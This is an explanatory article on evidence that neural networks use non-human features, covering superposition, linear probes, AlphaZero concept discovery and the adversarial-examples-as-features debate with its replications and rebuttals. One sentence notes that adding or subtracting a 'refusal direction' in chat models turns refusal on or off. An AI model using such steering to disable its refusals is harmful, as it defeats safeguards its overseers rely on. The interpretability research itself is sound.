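# Empirical evidence that neural networks use non-human concepts and features

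## What would count as a non-human concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the given data or objective. Such networks label photographs, write text and play board games, some of them better than any person. Their designers choose the task and the training procedure but do not write the steps by which the trained network solves the task, and those steps may differ from the ones a person would take. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have found both matches and mismatches. Whether a given finding counts as a "non-human concept" depends on how the term is defined and on how much the available tools can reveal about a network's internal workings.

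### Layers, activations and features

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. In the notation of *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a layer maps *x* to σ(*Wx* + *b*). It multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds constants *b*, and applies a fixed function σ to each result. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron. The activations are the numbers a network computes at its internal layers for a given input. A layer of 1,000 neurons turns every input into 1,000 such numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in 1,000-dimensional space.

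A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and can use, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Much interpretability research uses the working hypothesis that features correspond to directions in the space of the network's activations. If each feature *i* has direction *w*ᵢ and is present with strength *f*ᵢ, then the activations are roughly the sum *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … Some well-known support comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near the embedding for "queen". Some researchers dispute that result, and some features do not fit the hypothesis.

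*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) rejects defining a feature as a property that people understand. If AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had noticed, that structure should still count as a feature. Defining features by human understanding would rule out non-human features before anyone had looked for them.

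### More features than dimensions

A plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other, and a space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000. But a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with a layer of two neurons that must store amounts of red, green and blue. Each colour gets an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows are spaced 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). If the input is pure red at full strength, the layer stores the point (1, 0). To read a colour back, we multiply the stored point by that colour's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results. Red gives 1, while green and blue each give −1/2. Those two false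 readings are interference, caused by the overlap between the arrows. A ReLU sets them to zero, so for this input the layer recovers all three values exactly from two numbers.

The readings become inaccurate when several colours are present together. Red and green at full strength read back as 1/2 each. All three at full strength cancel to (0, 0), the same point as black. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) has the same point as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no method of reading can tell them apart. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Features of text are often sparse, since few sentences are both in French and about a dog.

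Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data learn such arrangements, but warned that it was unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Measuring this directly in a full-size network would require a list of its true features, which nobody has, so Gorton and Lewis (2025) used an indirect proxy in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

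### Self-play and tree search

Most networks learn from material that people made. Image classifiers learn from human labels and language models from human writing, so a human concept found in either may have come from the training data. Game programs trained by self-play are a cleaner case because they learn a game only by playing against themselves.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. Its network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) describes the training. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself with the help of a tree search. Training then moves its move probabilities closer to those the search produced, and its forecast closer to the game's actual result. The paper's training run lasted a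 million steps.

Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves, guided by the network. From the current position, the search follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the estimate to update its evaluation of the moves that led there. Each pass through a position is a visit, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. It is important to distinguish the network from the search because a surprising move can come from a concept in the network or from extensive search.

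### What machines know and people do not

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) offers the most explicit vocabulary for sorting such cases. It uses H for the concepts, knowledge and resulting capabilities that humans have, and M for those that machines have. M∩H is what both have, H−M is what only humans have, and M−H is what only machines have, including machine-unique concepts. Its standard example of a machine-unique concept is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators.

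"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps solve a task, and a unit because irrelevant information has been removed. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds. In practice, the paper tests whether one player can pass the concept to another and so improve the other's play. This standard is demanding because it excludes odd patterns in the activations that don't help anyone with a task.

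Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They set the first aside and treat the other two as one. So a concept can belong to M−H, the set of concepts that the machine has and humans lack, even if chess players already know every idea it is built from.

Which concepts count as non-human also changes over time, because a machine-unique concept becomes part of the overlap once people learn it. A small study in which four grandmasters trained on AlphaZero's moves suggests that people can learn some of these concepts. "Non-human" in this scheme means that people do not have the concept yet. A harder question is whether there are concepts that people could never have, or, as Levine puts it, whether an alien mind could carve up the world in ways ours cannot express. The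 chess study cannot answer this, because it kept only concepts that a second network could learn from examples.

### Five things called alien

Writers on AI use "alien" for findings that have little in common. At least five deserve separate treatment.

1. A signal people cannot perceive. Someone can alter a photograph too slightly for any viewer to notice and still make a network mislabel it, which is the basic form of an adversarial example.
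2. A different sense of what resembles what. Shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, an image classifier may answer "elephant" where people answer "cat".
3. An unfamiliar method. A small network trained on clock arithmetic can turn each number into angles and combine them with trigonometric identities.
4. A new combination of known ideas. In one chess position AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move, so that a queen sacrifice several moves later would work.
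5. A missing human idea. Go programs stronger than any professional have lost games by misjudging a large ring of stones whose danger an amateur can see.

The missing human idea belongs to H−M. The other four are candidates for M−H, though they fit the scheme imperfectly for different reasons. Angles and trigonometric identities are standard school mathematics, so the clock-arithmetic network uses familiar concepts in a surprising way. The signal in an altered photograph may be invisible to the eye but simple to measure with an instrument. Schut and colleagues merged two sources to cover cases like the chess combination. Players know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the grandmaster who faced this position did not find the plan.

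Evidence for one of the five is only weak evidence for the others. A network that reacts to patterns people can't see in photographs might still classify animals much as a zoologist would, and a program with a gap in its understanding of Go may have no concept that people lack.

### Finding a human concept without showing its use

Researchers usually look for a human concept inside a network with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations trained to detect that concept. In Levine's example, a language model has just read "The keys on the table", and the next word should be "are" rather than "is" because the subject is plural. To probe for this, a researcher collects activations from many sentences, labels each subject singular or plural, and fits weights so that the weighted sum exceeds some threshold when the subject is plural, without changing the network. The probe's score on new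 sentences indicates how well a weighted sum of the activations recovers grammatical number.

Such scores need baselines because random networks already make many properties linearly readable, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. McGrath and colleagues trained each chess probe on up to 100,000 positions and compared it with a probe on the raw board and another on an untrained network with random weights. They also tried probes on random labels. These comparisons guard against crediting training with information that was already easy to read in the input. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), probes more flexible than a weighted sum can also score well by exploiting noise when the activations don't contain the information being probed for.

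Even a perfect, well-controlled probe score doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and has three internal neurons. The first computes *i* + *j*, the second *i* + *j* + *k*, and the third *k*. The output copies only the second neuron. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the neurons hold 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. A probe reads *i* + *j* from the first neuron without error, but changing that neuron's value from 7 to 700 would leave the output at 12. The probe's result could therefore wrongly suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

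Intervening on a network can test how much it relies on a direction that a probe reads. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method from Elazar and colleagues in which researchers find that direction, remove it from the activations, and measure how much the network's performance changes. The effect can be small. Shi and colleagues report a study in which single neurons responded to French text in language models of different sizes. Switching off such a neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million weights and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In several chat models, a direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and Levine describes how adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off.

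Shi and colleagues arrange claims about features on six levels. A good probe supports the lowest two, that the activations carry the information and that a reader of a stated kind can extract it accurately. The four higher claims are that one has found the feature's own direction, that a reconstruction can replace the activations without changing behaviour, that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route, and that the full account predicts new cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses. Many reports that a network "has" a human concept rest on the lower levels, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation.

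### Features without a name

The opposite mistake is to treat a feature that nobody can describe, or a concept that no probe can find, as evidence of a non-human concept, when there are several more ordinary explanations.

A linear probe can miss a concept that a network represents. Shi and colleagues analyze a layer with a single neuron that stores two rare features, each either 0 or 1, as the difference between them. A value of 1 means that the first feature is present, −1 means that the second is, and 0 almost always means that neither is. Two ReLUs recover both features nearly perfectly when they are rare enough, but a linear probe can account for at most half the variation in either, no matter how rare they are.

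Neurons can also be harder to interpret than the features they represent. Suppose two neurons each represent one feature. Rotating this representation by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, so each neuron looks like a confusing mixture when inspected alone. The features themselves have not changed, and reversing the rotation recovers them fully. Superposition produces similar mixtures that no rotation can separate. Some features are also curved. Language models appear to represent the days of the week around a circle, and a method that looks only for single directions may split that circle into pieces that mean little on their own.

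Finally, the researcher may lack the right word for a human concept, or may have left it off the list. McGrath and colleagues added 116 chess concepts of their own to those they took from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, but even a long list has gaps. A successful label also doesn't prove that a feature is human. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because words refer to existing ideas, and that a new concept might need a new term. Showing that a concept is non-human therefore requires evidence that the network uses it and separate evidence that it is absent from the human record.

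### Concepts and goals

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. It concerns what is possible and does not predict which goals a given training method will produce.

Unfamiliar concepts differ from unfamiliar goals, because a concept is part of how a system represents its world and a goal is what it tries to bring about. AlphaZero's training rewarded the result of the game, which human beginners also care about, but some of the resulting plans struck grandmasters as unnatural. A system could also pursue an unfamiliar goal using familiar concepts. Levine observes that a drone can use the same map and flying skills for different goals, such as delivering a pizza or a bomb. Levine adds that a harmless goal does not make the drone safe, because if its map marks a highway as the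 delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

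## Image features that predict the label but that people cannot see

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a label such as "cat" or "truck". Adversarial examples are photographs altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the correct label, both in the training set and in new photographs, that classifiers learn these patterns because they raise accuracy, and that attacks work by reversing them. Most earlier explanations, which followed reports of adversarial examples in 2013 and 2014, treated them as defects caused by overfitting (learning accidents of the training images) or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

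If that is right, a classifier uses features of photographs that people cannot see, and those features are candidates for M−H, the set of concepts that only machines have.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. A measure of how furry the picture is would count, and so would any weighted sum of pixels. To put all features on the same scale, they shift and scale each one to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. For simplicity, they define their terms for a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, such as cat and dog.

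A feature is *ρ*-useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0.

E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so *ρ* is a lower bound on how strongly the feature correlates with the label.

A feature is *γ*-robustly useful if it stays useful when an attacker interferes:

E[ inf over *δ* in Δ(*x*) of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0.

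Here *δ* is a change added to the pixels, and Δ(*x*) is the set of changes the attacker may make to image *x*. The symbol inf (infimum) means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with *ρ* clearly above zero but fails the second for every *γ* ≥ 0.

Suppose *y* · *f*(*x*) averages 0.9 for some feature, and the attacker can lower it by 0.1 on every image. The average is still 0.8 after the attack, so the feature is robust. If a fainter feature averages 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2. That feature helps on ordinary images but points to the wrong label on attacked ones.

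The attacker can change an image by at most a set amount, *ε*. In most of these experiments, the size of a change is its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the image, alters each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps in which screens usually display brightness.

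In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and outputs the sign. Ordinary training favors features only for their correlation with the label, so it doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. Adversarial training searches for the permitted change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered image. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the error and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the permitted limit. A network trained this way can't rely on features that a permitted change can reverse.

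### The "robustified" training set

Nobody has a list of non-robust features to delete, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out of photographs.

For each CIFAR-10 training image *x*, they recorded the activations *g*(*x*) in the robust network's last layer before the output. They then took a randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as *x*. They gave the resulting image the label of *x*. Any pattern that the robust network does not use should remain roughly as it was in the starting image, and since that image was chosen without regard to the label, the pattern now carries no information about it. They trained a new network on these images, with no attacks during training, and tested it on normal test images.

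| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered test images | Attacked, *ε* = 0.25 | Attacked, *ε* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control images came from the same procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. Training on them gave no robustness, so the robustness in the third row came from the choice of features, not from rebuilding the images. To a person, the control images look more like the random starting picture than like the image whose label they carry, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of normal test images correctly.

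Networks trained on the robustified set gained only part of the filter network's robustness, with 48% accuracy against its 82% at the smaller attack size. Some of the gap comes from differences between rebuilt and ordinary images, since the same kind of network kept 62.49% accuracy under attack on robustified test images. Weak attacks can make a network look more robust than it is, so Ilyas and colleagues also tried a different attack method and attacks of up to 2,500 steps, which lowered accuracy by at most two points. New networks with a different architecture (layout of layers) from the filter network gave the same results, so the images probably didn't just encode the filter network's weights.

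### Images that look mislabelled

The robustified set shows that removing some features makes a classifier more robust, but not that those features are useful by themselves. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which all or nearly all the labels look wrong to a person.

The researchers took a training image, such as a bird, and picked a target label, such as "cat". They altered the image using PGD with *ε* = 0.5 until an ordinary classifier labeled it "cat", then stored it with that label. The altered image still looks like a bird to people. The researchers did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on normal images with correct labels. They ran one version with random target labels and another with a fixed rule that moved each class to the next, so birds were labeled "cat", cats were labeled "deer", and so on.

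They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that groups photographs into nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, turtles and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on nine equally common kinds of animal. The fixed-label score is lower but more informative, because the visible content in that training set consistently points to a wrong answer. Everything labelled "cat", for example, looks like a bird. A network that learned from what people can see would label real birds "cat" and score close to zero. The trained network instead classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and gave the label that training had paired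 with the visible content for only 16.2%.

In the most important check, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to guide the alterations. A new network trained on the resulting fixed-label set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned the visible shapes with their wrong names, as a person would. The transfer of correct labels therefore depends on alterations aimed at an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10, the original random-label and fixed-label networks scored 55% and 44%.

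Schut and colleagues test chess concepts in a similar way, by teaching them to another player. Here, one network learned to classify real photographs by training on images altered using another network, whereas a person taught with the same images and labels would have learned to call birds cats.

### Why attacks carry over between networks

Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others, including classifiers with a different architecture and different training images. Patterns present in the photographs would explain this better than accidents of one network would. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably have learned some of the same patterns, and an attack that reverses those patterns will work on both.

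Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation. They made a fixed-label training set with a ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers, and trained five architectures on it. An architecture that learns well from the set must be good at picking up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, so attacks on the ResNet-50 should also fool ordinary classifiers of that architecture more often. The architectures with higher test accuracy were more susceptible to transferred attacks. The trend rests on only five architectures, but it supports the explanation in a test that could have contradicted it.

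### Two clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case mathematically. Two classes form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points, one centred on *μ* and the other on −*μ*, with the same spread Σ. If the coordinates vary independently, the best ordinary classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate with very little spread therefore gets a large weight, even if the two classes are close together on it.

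For example, suppose *μ* = (1, 0.2), with variance 1 on the first coordinate and 0.01 on the second. The weights are then 1 and 20. The classifier is right about 99% of the time, but it depends heavily on the second coordinate, and moving a typical point by about 0.25 changes the predicted label. The second coordinate is a non-robust feature because, although it predicts the labels of new points from the same clouds, a small push reverses it.

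Robust training learns the same centres but replaces the spread Σ by

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/*λ*)*I* + √((1/*λ*)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where *I* stands for equal spread in every direction and *λ* shrinks as the attacker's limit grows. The effect is to treat narrow coordinates as if they were wider. With *λ* = 10 the weights in the example become roughly 0.84 and 1.46. An attacker now has to move a typical point by about 0.67 to change its label, and accuracy on unaltered points drops to about 91%.

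In this model, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance measure implied by the spread of the data and the one people chose to define which changes count as small. For a fixed total spread, the attacker does least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a human-centred phenomenon, because people decide what counts as small. They don't claim that robustness must always reduce accuracy, and they give a related example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it.

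### The exchange in *Distill*

*Distill*, an online machine learning journal, invited other researchers to comment on the paper and published six comments in August 2019. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, initially doubted the results, but each independently replicated the mislabelled-image experiments. None of the commenters' replication attempts failed. The disagreement was about what the results mean.

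Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the altered images might contain faint traces of robust features. An attack that turns a bird into a "cat" could add a weak but ordinary cat-like pattern, and a new network might learn from that. Goh took ten features from a provably robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on those features alone. It reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 test images when trained on the random-label set, well above the 10% expected from guessing, and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-label set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the original paper's figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, which would make the leaked share larger. Features from a deeper robust network might have revealed more leakage.

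Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to the comments on their work in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They agreed with Goh about the random-label set and said that this concern was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-label set. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by only 0.1. Random labels make the feature uninformative, so the attack can give it a slight correlation with the new label. With fixed wrong labels, the feature starts out strongly correlated with the wrong class, and a change of 0.1 is too small to reverse that. Goh's result of 6.81% supports their argument, so the fixed-label results are more reliable.

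*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also pointed out that, under the definition, a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one may count as useful and non-robust, although neither part is both. Engstrom and colleagues conceded this but replied that such mixtures could not explain the experiment. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so the robust part would keep pointing to the wrong label, and a network trained on the fixed-label set would fail on normal images.

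Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples with perturbations that do not help a new network classify images. Each step of the attack pushes the target network's output toward the wrong label while keeping ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, on the right one, which steers the attack away from anything the networks share. With L2 attacks, these examples fooled the target network 99.3% of the time, against 99.9% for ordinary ones, but fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, against 82.5%. Training a network on such images, with labels shifted by a fixed rule, gave 2.8% accuracy on the true labels and 70.8% on the shifted ones, so the network learned what a person would have learned from the same images and labels.

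Nakkiran also described a task with no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can solve the task and withstand very large changes to the images. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, then changed the network's answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the fragility came from memorizing the wrong labels.

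Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They said they had meant only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing bugs would not eliminate the problem. They also noted that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer between networks, and that training on them does not help a network classify ordinary images. This fits their claim that attacks transfer when networks share features.

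Two of Nakkiran's other points are harder to dismiss. First, the formal definition of non-robust features excludes almost nothing, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by definition, and the argument depends mainly on the experiments. Second, the replication results vary. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on the fixed-label set learn the invisible association better than the visible one, and their figures of 43.7% and 16.2% suggest this. Nakkiran's ordinary L2 attacks, with an *ε* of 2.5 instead of the original 0.5, gave a narrower gap of 33.2% to 27.3%. When attacks were limited to 8/255 on each pixel value, the order reversed, with 23.7% for the invisible association (the true labels) and 40.4% for the visible one (the shifted labels). The networks learned the invisible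 association in every case, but whether they learned it better than the visible one depended on the kind of attack.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace briefly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the 50,000 training images. Discarding the correctly labelled images left 18,768 ordinary photographs, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified digits with 91.04% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the mislabelled-image experiment is a case of distillation, in which a new network acquires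 a trained network's knowledge by training on its outputs, and that distillation works without the alterations.

The authors replied that passing on features is exactly what they had proposed. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a new network can learn the same association from that mistake. If adversarial alterations contained only accidents, a new network could learn nothing useful from them. The authors added that distillation alone can't explain why networks learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's images, which also carry a trained network's answers.

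That reply holds up, but Wallace's result does show that learning from absurd-looking labels isn't by itself evidence of invisible features, since a feature like green grass is visible. The case for invisible features rests on the fixed-label set, where what people can see is misleading and only a tiny alteration points the right way.

### Superposition as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis proposed in August 2025 that adversarial examples arise, perhaps mainly, because networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. If a hundred features each overlap by 0.2 with the direction for "cat", adding 0.05 of one of them raises the cat reading by 0.01, which the network's thresholds filter out. Adding 0.05 of all hundred raises it by 1, as much as a real cat might. Ordinary photographs rarely contain all hundred together, so the overlap does little harm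 in normal use, but an attacker can add them deliberately and can exploit such overlaps at every layer.

They give four lines of evidence, the first of which is theoretical. Superposition would explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since such changes would contain traces of many unrelated features. It would also explain why robust networks are easier to interpret, and why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since reducing the overlap between features leaves room for fewer of them. For the mislabelled-image result, they suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right.

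The second line of evidence comes from toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are sparser, so experimenters can control superposition by varying sparsity. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each by changing its inputs by 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per neuron, except for a dip where features form pairs pointing in opposite directions.

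For the third, they reversed the experiment by training the toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per neuron than ordinary ones. In the one pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice the average overlap of the robust one. Some robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

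The fourth concerns ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either normally or against attacks of three sizes. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly by fitting sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. With the same number of features allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 dictionary features on average, compared with 128 for images altered by a simple one-step attack and 351 for images attacked with PGD. Gorton and Lewis corrected their chart of the ratios between these counts in September 2025, after finding a plotting bug that had exaggerated the difference.

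In the toy models, changing superposition changes robustness, and changing robustness changes superposition. No method exists for setting the amount of superposition in a real classifier, so the ResNet18 experiment shows only that making the network more robust lowers its reconstruction error, a stand-in measure of superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can think of nothing except less superposition that would lower this error. But adversarial training might also make the network drop features because they are fragile, and this would make it easier to reconstruct too.

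### Joining the two accounts

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap between them. Elimadi used the same toy setting of 100 features and 20 neurons, and counted a feature as dropped when its direction had shrunk to almost nothing. Across four levels of sparsity, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones.

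Elimadi then built data with known features. Thirty had a high amplitude of 6.0 and represented robust features, and 70 had a low amplitude of 0.2 and represented non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is perfect, but the set-up makes it almost inevitable. The attacker can change an input by up to 10% of the average input size. Strong features account for most of that size, so the limit is roughly 1. No weak feature can exceed 0.2, so the attacker can always overwhelm it. These networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than predict labels, so "non-robust" here means faint, not "predictive of the label but easy to reverse". Elimadi acknowledges that the data only approximate the original definition and names tests on real networks as the next step.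 The paper shows that the two accounts can fit together, but leaves open whether they do in a classifier of photographs.

### Patterns in the world or side effects of storage

Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as properties of photographs. On their view, these features would exist even if nobody had built a neural network, and an instrument could in principle measure them. A classifier with unlimited storage would still learn them because they help it predict the label. People cannot see them because of how human vision works.

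If superposition fully explains adversarial patterns, they look alien only because of how networks store features. Each stored feature might be familiar, such as fur, wheels or grass, and an adversarial pattern would be a mixture of hundreds of them, each too faint to see. A larger network with no overlap between its features would not be vulnerable to these patterns. The patterns would then be weak evidence for non-human concepts, because a mixture could look strange even if every concept in it were human.

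Neither mechanism explains every case. The two-cloud classifier has one weight per coordinate and nothing in superposition, yet a small change to the input fools it. Superposition also plays no part in the usual explanation of Nakkiran's black and white squares, in which memorized errors cause the vulnerability. But in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, no feature is more fragile than another, and packing the features more tightly is enough to make the networks vulnerable.

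The fixed-label experiment is the strongest evidence that something in the photographs is involved. The new network started from its own random weights, and the effect also appeared in other architectures. The new network could classify normal images only if the alterations contained something that also occurs in normal images of the target class. Interference peculiar to the first network would not have helped, as Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks showed. The experiment can't settle whether that something is a pattern no person has ever noticed or a combination of many familiar patterns, each present only faintly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) again questioned whether non-robust features are real and useful, given that researchers extract them from networks trained on labels. A full-size classifier with no superposition would distinguish the two accounts, since it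 would still be easy to fool under only one of them, but nobody knows how to build one.

### How robust classifiers are now

Adversarial training remains the most widely studied defence, and researchers measure its progress with a standard test, AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended networks and found that most were over ten percentage points less robust than reported.

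Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. After years of work on these 32-by-32-pixel images, the most robust network still misclassifies about one in four when attacked with changes that most people would hardly notice. The CIFAR-10 entries in the comparison run only to 2024, so newer defences may do better.

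On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the 30 robust networks average 73.12% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack. Ordinary networks of the same architectures are 8.5 points more accurate on unaltered images. Both accounts predict that robust networks will have lower accuracy on these images, one because a robust network does not use some patterns that predict the label, the other because it has room for fewer features.

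These scores also apply only to the type of attack tested. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 networks under nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy across the attacks fell below random guessing. A network may still rely on features that one kind of small change can reverse, even after it has stopped relying on those that another kind can reverse.

Robustness does not make a classifier classify images as people do, either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers, which keep between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. On images designed to make each of them disagree with another robust classifier, they matched human viewers' answers about as often as a coin toss would.

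## How image networks and people differ on the same pictures

Most researchers who build adversarial examples judge by eye whether a person would notice the change. Since 2018, several groups have instead shown the altered pictures to people and counted their answers. Others have compared people with networks on which objects they treat as most alike, or on the mistakes they make with degraded photographs. If an alteration also shifts people's answers, even slightly, there is less reason to think the pattern behind it is a concept that only machines have.

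### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

A faint signal might affect what a person sees at a glance but not after a longer look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore showed 38 people each photograph for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise. Viewers then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers designed the alterations to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 or 40 out of 255, depending on the trial, which is visible but rarely changes what an unhurried viewer thinks the picture shows.

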